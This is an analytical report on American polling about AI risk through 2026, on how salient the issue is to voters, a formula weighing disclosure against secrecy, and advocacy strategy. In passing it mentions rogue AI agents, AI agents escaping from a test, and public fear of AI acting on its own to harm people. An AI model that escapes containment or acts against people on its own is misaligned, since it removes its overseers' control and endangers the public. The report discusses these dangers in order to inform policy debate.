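Most arguments for keeping quiet about AI risk date from a time when few people outside the field had heard of it. By the autumn of 2026, large majorities of Americans told pollsters that AI worried them. That concern removes some of the reasons for silence, but publishing a dangerous training method or an unrepaired software flaw is no safer than before. It also changes what campaigners need to do, since people who already believe a warning gain little from hearing it again.

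### What the polls asked

Worry about AI was common within months of ChatGPT's release. In May 2023, most of the 1,819 adults polled by Quinnipiac University said AI could threaten humanity (The Hill, *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, 2023). The same month, 61% of the 4,415 adults polled by Reuters and Ipsos said AI could threaten civilisation, including 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters (Papadopoulos, *61% of Americans believe AI threatens civilization, reveals new poll*, 2023). Later that year, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up (Vox, *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*).

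In 2026 pollsters asked about AI catastrophe in several ways. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September after weeks of news about rogue AI agents, measured how concerned people were. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a survey by the magazine The Argument that asked 3,008 registered voters how likely extinction was. Politico and ABC News asked people to grade the risk.

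| When | Pollster | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Quinnipiac, reported by The Hill | Whether AI will threaten or help humanity | Threaten 54%, help 31% |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos, reported by Papadopoulos | Whether AI could threaten civilisation | Agree 61%, disagree 22% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument, reported by Jain | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Likely 27% |
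| September 2026 | Politico, reported by The Blaze | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned people are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35% |
| October 2026 | ABC News | How high the risk of human extinction is | High 33% |

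Quinnipiac's figures of 54% in 2023 and 73% in 2026 come from different questions, so they do not show that fear of AI rose. In 2023 people had to choose between calling AI a threat and calling it a help, so anyone who expected both had to leave one out. In 2026 they could say they were "somewhat concerned", and people are often concerned about dangers they think unlikely. The share of Americans who fear the destruction of humanity also depends on where an analyst draws the line. In Politico's poll, it is 17% if only "almost certain" counts, 37% if "significant" is included, and 63% if "moderate" is included too.

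Questions that pollsters repeat in the same words are better evidence of change. The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. It was 53% in September, so the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings that followed do not seem to have raised it. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society in September 2026, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, but a change that small could easily be chance.

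Opinion has therefore become more negative by several points over a year or two, a much smaller change than the one in the news. But none of these repeated questions mentions extinction, and belief in that danger may have grown faster.

Two other surveys published in the autumn measured different worries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. Chapman University has surveyed Americans' fears since 2014 and first asked about AI in 2026. According to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (2026), 51.9% feared that AI would harm the political process, the third most common fear, and 49.7% feared that it would hurt the economy. The margin of error was almost 4 points, so the fears ranked third to tenth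 were practically level. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* notes that Chapman collected its data in the spring, so the results cannot reflect the summer's attacks.

People agree more about remedies than about the size of the danger. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. This question is a better test than the one in which 91% said it was important to have "guardrails", because it mentioned a drawback. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested support harder by presenting most policies alongside the strongest objection to each. Voters preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban.

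### People who believe it and vote on something else

Salience is how much weight people give an issue relative to others, as distinct from what they believe about it. Trippenbach and colleagues link salience to policy because governments respond to the problems the public ranks highest. In The Argument's survey, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

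Twenty-five percent of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did rank AI that high. The other 4% or so who ranked AI that high did not expect extinction, and were perhaps worried about jobs or data centres. These figures are rough because of rounding, but they suggest that AI could become a higher priority for voters without a matching rise in concern about extinction.

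In November 2026, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers tackling the world's biggest problems, made the case for working to make AI risk matter more to the public. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. He argues that politicians fear public opinion, and above all being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. He thinks the American government could stop a race to superintelligence fairly easily if AI risk became one of the country's top two or three priorities. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need enormously expensive machines that are made in a handful of factories and kept in buildings at known locations.

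The last part of this argument is plausible for American companies but less certain for China, which Wiblin expects the United States to persuade, pay or pressure. The hardest step is making the issue a top priority. Wiblin says that opinion is shifting rapidly, but answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm hardly changed between March and September. In the CBS News (2026) exit poll at the November midterms, voters choosing their most important issue from a list most often picked the economy, followed by the state of democracy. Wiblin himself estimated that AI ranked perhaps fourth or fifth among the causes of the swing against the government, which would be a considerable rise since June.

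Salience can jump when a danger stops being hypothetical. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning Roe v. Wade, which protected the right to abortion, would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis will cause a similar jump for AI. A campaign that waits for a crisis saves money but may have little time left to influence what happens next.

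### A rule for deciding whether to tell

The formula below illustrates how public awareness affects the choice between speech and silence. It is this report's own, and its numbers are guesses chosen to make the reasoning clear.

Value of telling = (1 − k_b)·p_b·B − (1 − k_h)·p_h·H

The letter b stands for people who could use the information to help, such as voters, legislators and safety researchers, and h stands for people who could use it to do harm, such as an investor who would fund another competitor. For each group, k is the chance that its members already know the information, and p is the chance that learning it makes them act. B is the benefit if the first group acts, and H is the harm if the second group acts. People who already know drop out of the sum, because telling them again changes nothing.

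Suppose B and H are both 100, p_b is 0.02, and p_h is 0.05. Learning that AI could be immensely powerful is then more likely to make someone build it than to make someone else restrain it, as advocates of silence fear.

| Case | k_b | k_h | Benefit | Harm | Value of telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general risk, when few people have heard of it | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4.0 | −2.1 |
| The general risk, when most people have heard of it | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
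| A technical detail that hardly anyone knows | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 4.75 | −2.85 |

Telling people does more good than harm when (1 − k_b)/(1 − k_h) exceeds (p_h·H)/(p_b·B), which is 2.5 with these guesses. The value of (1 − k_b)/(1 − k_h) is about 1.2 in the first case, 15 in the second and 1 in the third. Greater public awareness does not by itself make telling worthwhile. If both groups were always equally aware, the value would stay at 1, and telling would do net harm whether 5% or 95% of people had heard. Telling becomes worthwhile in the second case because nearly everyone who might join the race already knows, while many people who might help do not.

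Some evidence supports those guesses about who knows. The heads of frontier developers have told the UN Security Council about the danger, so every large investor and major government has very likely heard that AI could be very powerful. As for the public, The Straits Times reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

The forum post *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a lower figure from a stricter test. The survey asked 300 Americans, without mentioning AI, to name three events that might cause human extinction within a century, and counted those who named AI or something similar. The sample was small and came from the internet, and the post describes its method as rough. Setting k_b at 0.24 instead of 0.7 raises the value of telling from +0.5 to about +1.4, because more potential helpers have yet to hear.

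Other guesses reverse the answer in both cases. In the second case, telling is worth −0.4 if only 80% of the people who could do harm already know, and it breaks even at 88%. Its value also becomes negative if the possible harm is more than six times the possible benefit. In the first case, if learning about the risk had been equally likely to move both groups (p = 0.02 for each), telling would have been worth +0.3 even when almost nobody knew. A reader who doubts that early warnings drew many people into building AI can accept the formula and still think the silence of the 2010s was a mistake.

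The formula also leaves out salience, since it counts only people who learn something new. Suppose a campaign raises the share who act from 2% to 3% among the 70% of helpers who already know. That adds 0.7 to the benefit, slightly more than the 0.6 from informing everyone who has not heard. But if the campaign also makes the people who could do harm take AI more seriously, and the share of them who act also rises by one percentage point, it adds 0.98 to the harm. Making people care more is safe only if the message makes them care about caution. This is the same as the distinction in the race models between fear of disaster and fear of losing.

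### Why details stay dangerous

Public worry does not change the third case. People can believe that AI threatens human survival without knowing how to train a stronger model or get past a chatbot's safeguards, and criminals do not learn how to do either from polls about that belief. The chance that wrongdoers already know a particular unpublished detail depends on who has discovered it. Most of the public could not use the detail, so a worried voter gains almost nothing from reading it.

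Telling only the people who can help is much better than telling everyone. If a developer could give the detail to all of them, with a 5% chance that it leaked to everyone else, the expected harm would fall from 4.75 to about 0.24 and the value of telling would rise to about +1.7. Coordinated disclosure does this for software flaws, but there is no equally harmless group of experts to tell about a cheaper way to train powerful models.

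### Five groups with the same secret

The formula describes one person's decision, but several groups often hold the same information, and any of them could release it by mistake, however sensible the others are. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five well-meaning laboratories discover the same dangerous method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty laboratories, it is 88%.

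Laboratories that read the same papers and consult the same advisers will often make the same mistake, so the true chance of a wrong release may be lower than 41%. Each group can reduce this risk by asking why the others have kept quiet and publishing only after some of them agree. If at least three of the five had to think publication safe, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 41% to about 1%.

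Requiring everyone to agree is a bad remedy, because it blocks warnings that people need. If each of five groups has a 90% chance of recognising a warning that ought to go out, all five recognise it only 59% of the time, and a single mistaken objector is enough to suppress it. A majority vote would release it 99% of the time. Conjecture's rule that every member of a secret project had to agree before releasing anything makes it more likely that a needed warning is suppressed.

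People can also fail to give a warning that nobody would object to. Each person who has noticed a danger may assume that somebody better placed will speak, and the more people have noticed, the more reasonable this assumption seems. If each of five employees has a 70% chance of leaving a report to the others, there is a 17% chance that nobody makes it. Wiblin thinks many people who fear AI make this mistake with their friends, families and representatives. On most issues, he writes, American congressional offices hear from almost nobody, so they take one personal letter as a sign that other constituents are worried too. In surveys he cites, more than 90% of congressional staff said that a visit or a personal email would help to sway an undecided member. Staff have some reason to exaggerate how carefully they listen, but writing a letter takes little effort.

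Thousands of people have already made the general argument that AI could be catastrophic, so withholding it now protects very little. Someone who discovers a new technical detail still has good reason to consult others before releasing it. An employee who finds a safety failure falls between these cases and can usually report the failure without revealing the method involved.

### Awareness, understanding and demands

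People who don't associate AI with extinction need to hear that serious researchers do, and why. In 2023, that was the main task of outreach. A campaign aimed at the whole American public would now spend much of its money on people who have already heard the warning, though low unprompted awareness suggests that many have not absorbed it.

People who have heard about the risks of AI often misunderstand them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Both dangers are real, but they call for different laws. A government that feared only misuse might reserve the most powerful models for its own trusted staff, which would not help if nobody could control the models.

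Misunderstandings about the remedy also matter. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), many people who hear "slow down AI" picture someone switching off ChatGPT. But companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and leave today's products running. A voter who does not know this may oppose a limit that would affect them very little, or support one and feel cheated when the chatbots stay. Company leaders are poorly placed to explain the difference, since 74% of Americans have little or no trust in them.

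Once people understand the danger, they need something to ask for. Almost everyone supports independent safety standards, but people still have to settle who writes them, which models they cover and what happens to a company that fails to meet them. Quinnipiac also asked people to choose among four options on the pace of development, and 47% preferred to slow down, while 30% preferred to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. A group that wants a complete halt therefore has to change minds, whereas one that wants enforceable standards mostly has to turn existing agreement into pressure. Wiblin advises people who write to a politician to make one specific request, and to say plainly if they fear extinction so that the office does not file their letter under general complaints about AI.

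Wiblin advises drafting laws before the next shock. He thinks such a shock would bring in legislators who know little about AI and a public furious enough to want to punish the companies. He guesses that better-informed groups would rally behind the slogan "ban superintelligence". That slogan can lead to a workable law only if campaigners have already agreed on what the ban covers and how inspectors would enforce it.

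Different audiences will need different messages at the same time. A legislator's adviser may be ready to argue over a definition while many of the legislator's constituents are first hearing that AI agents can escape from a test. Those constituents would struggle to follow a campaign that had moved on to detailed demands, but repeating the basic warning to the adviser would waste the adviser's time.

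### What could turn opinion back

Public worry can fade without anybody changing their mind. Chapman University's *What Americans Fear Most in 2025* (2025) reports that fears of global conflict and economic collapse swing sharply from year to year, often following the tone of public debate more than events. Chapman's 2026 survey also found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. Familiarity may have reassured them, or people who like technology may use AI more. In *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026), the AI safety writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse remarks on how quickly people got used to a phone that talks to them in fluent English.

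Feeling helpless can also tire people. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a Minnesota truck driver who feared for his job, thought of *The Terminator*, and said he could do nothing to control where AI went. More warnings will not help him much, but giving him something specific to ask of his senator might.

If worry did fade, the old case for secrecy would not return. Voters would care less, but investors and governments would still remember that AI is powerful. In the formula, k would stay high for both groups while fewer helpers acted, so campaigners would have more reason to work on salience.

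A false alarm could do more damage as the public grows more worried. On 30 November 2026, Rodriguez (2026) told listeners in *It's still up to us in 2027* that humanity could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months if progress sped up as some experts expected. She said that such predictions were hard to make and that people might have longer. If May 2028 arrives without an obvious disaster, opponents will use her forecast as they would a failed one from Amodei. Her supporters could reply that the point of no return had passed unseen, but nobody could check that. One group's failed prediction can damage every other group's credibility, so the unilateralist's curse applies to dramatic forecasts as well as to secrets. Forecasters would therefore be wise to show a forecast to sceptical colleagues before broadcasting it.

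Violence could have a similar effect. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Polls from that autumn show that the public was still worried about AI, although they did not measure whether people thought worse of campaigners. The article argues for a broader movement, which would at least make it harder for opponents to treat one violent person as typical.

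The most dangerous reversal would be for the public to stay frightened but demand that the United States win the AI race. So far there is little sign of this. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the opposite. A Fox News poll the previous December found a similar split. But Republicans give more weight than Democrats to competing with China, and only about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats.

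People gave these answers when American companies led in AI. If a Chinese company released a model clearly better than any American one, or Chinese agents attacked an American power grid, the same fear could lead the public to demand that America catch up, as it did after Sputnik in 1957. Officials who already know how powerful AI could be would then have voters urging them to hurry, and private warnings could not easily restrain them. Karnofsky's message that an uncontrollable system threatens whoever builds it is therefore worth spreading while the public still prefers caution.
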